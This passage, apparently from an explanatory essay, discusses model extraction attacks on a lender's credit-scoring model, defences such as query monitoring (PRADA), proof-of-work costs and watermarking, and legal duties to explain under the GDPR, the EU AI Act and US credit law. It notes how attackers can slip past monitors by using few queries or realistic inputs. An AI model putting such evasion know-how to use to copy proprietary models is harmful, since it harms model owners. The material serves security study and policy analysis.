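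Quiring and colleagues transferred the boundary test to machine learning. They marked a margin along the edges of each leaf of a decision tree, with a width that depended on where the training data lay. Honest queries resemble the training data and mostly fall outside the margins, while the 2016 extraction attack has to query inside them to find the splits. They report that monitoring the margins effectively counters this attack. The result may not hold for attacks that never search for the boundary.

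*PRADA* monitors the distances between queries instead. Distances between an ordinary customer's inputs vary in a regular way, while those between artificial inputs generated from one another usually don't. According to its abstract, the method detected all earlier extraction attacks without a false alarm. But in the two earlier attacks reproduced in the paper, at least 99.9% of the queries were artificial. An attacker with enough real pictures would be much harder to detect this way.

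Monitoring is weakest against attacks that need few queries. Seven randomly chosen applicants would nearly always be enough to recover the lender's formula from exact scores, and they would not look suspicious. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Aïvodji and colleagues also observed that an attack using counterfactuals can look like normal use when it needs few queries. Releasing detailed explanations therefore makes monitoring less effective, because it reduces the number of queries an attacker needs.

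Even so, monitoring has an advantage over the other restrictions, because the owner can learn from it. If the lender's staff noticed an account repeating the same bisection along x1 with different values of x2, they would have good reason to ask whether x2 matters after all.

### Duties to explain

Many owners aren't free to choose how much they disclose. Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets.

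The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the particular case. National law can't automatically deny access because trade secrets are at stake.

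This reduces the conflict between explanation and secrecy but doesn't remove it. The lender doesn't have to publish x1 + x2·x3, and a regulator can examine the formula in confidence. But telling an applicant how different data would have changed her result comes close to giving her a counterfactual, which is among the more useful explanations for someone trying to copy the model. The lender also can't avoid the duty to explain by pleading ignorance, because that duty requires it to find out what it actually did.

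The EU's AI Act requires both disclosure and security for high-risk systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output, which could help a lender that rents its model and knows little about it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 15 requires appropriate protection against attacks, including attacks on confidentiality.

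An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 13 and 15 will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in another chapter but concerns only high-risk systems. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

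In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, either in an adverse-action notice or on request. Zhong and colleagues quote Rohit Chopra, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2022, as saying that applicants have the same right even when a company uses "a complex algorithm that it doesn't understand". For the lender in the example, a notice based on its documentation would sometimes be wrong. An applicant with x1 = 0.3, x2 = 0.9 and x3 = −0.8 has a score of −0.42, and someone who believes that only x1 matters could not explain why the lender refused her.

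Faithful Defense may also conflict with the rules on these notices. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored. If a lender adds "under 25" to an explanation when its model ignores age, it is doubtful that the notice meets this standard, even though everyone who fits the description would be refused. The notice might also lead the applicant to believe that the lender discriminated against her because of her age. A lender could reduce the risk by adding only conditions that appear elsewhere in its rules, but this would reveal more of those rules.

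### The dispute over secrecy

Security engineers have long distrusted protection that depends on hiding how a system works. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, Asokan applies this principle to attackers who adapt to a defence, and concludes that current ways to prevent, slow or detect extraction are not effective. The lender is worse off than someone using a cipher, because it has no key to replace. If the product of x2 and x3 becomes known, the lender can only retrain the model or accept the consequences.

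One way to apply the principle is to work out what an attacker could do with full knowledge of the model, then make that harmless. If x2 is income, for instance, the lender can check it against payslips, so an applicant who knows the formula has to earn more rather than just claim to. If she does earn more and the model is right about what that implies, the lender loses nothing by her knowing the formula. Verification doesn't help an owner whose main asset is the model itself, since a competitor can copy it without lying about income.

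Zhao and colleagues note, however, that hiding a model behind an interface gives it some protection, and few owners would publish their parameters just because determined outsiders might recover them. Even a breakable restriction can be worthwhile if it makes an attack cost more than it earns. Dziedzic and colleagues' *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), which Asokan cites, applies this idea by making users' computers solve a puzzle before they get an answer, with harder puzzles for queries that reveal more.

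Whether such increases deter copying depends on the original cost. At Google's minimum price in 2016, withholding scores would have raised the average cost of copying a two-class logistic regression from about 2 cents to 41 cents, which would not have deterred anyone who stood to gain a loan. But a twentyfold increase would raise the cost of a $10,000 attack to $200,000, and many copiers might prefer to train their own model. Raising query costs therefore protects large neural networks better than the small models that many lenders use.

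In the March 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists query limits and the detection of suspicious queries among the defences against extraction. It warns that motivated attackers with enough resources may get around these defences.

Owners could also try to deter copying by making it provable. One method returns wrong answers to a small number of queries, so that a copy can be identified by the errors it repeats. For a lender, that would mean deliberately deciding some applications wrongly. Asokan adds that these schemes are often easy to defeat, and that a dishonest owner can use some of them to falsely accuse the maker of an independent model of copying. They can also interfere with other defences, such as differential privacy, so adding one protection may weaken another.

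Secrecy also hinders people who would have helped the owner. The auditors in the earlier cases who found that face classifiers failed on darker-skinned women sent queries that could have looked much like an attack. Blocking such queries may slow attackers, but the owner also loses a chance to hear about mistakes its staff have missed. The owner could avoid some of this loss by giving registered auditors a higher query limit and asking them to report what they find.
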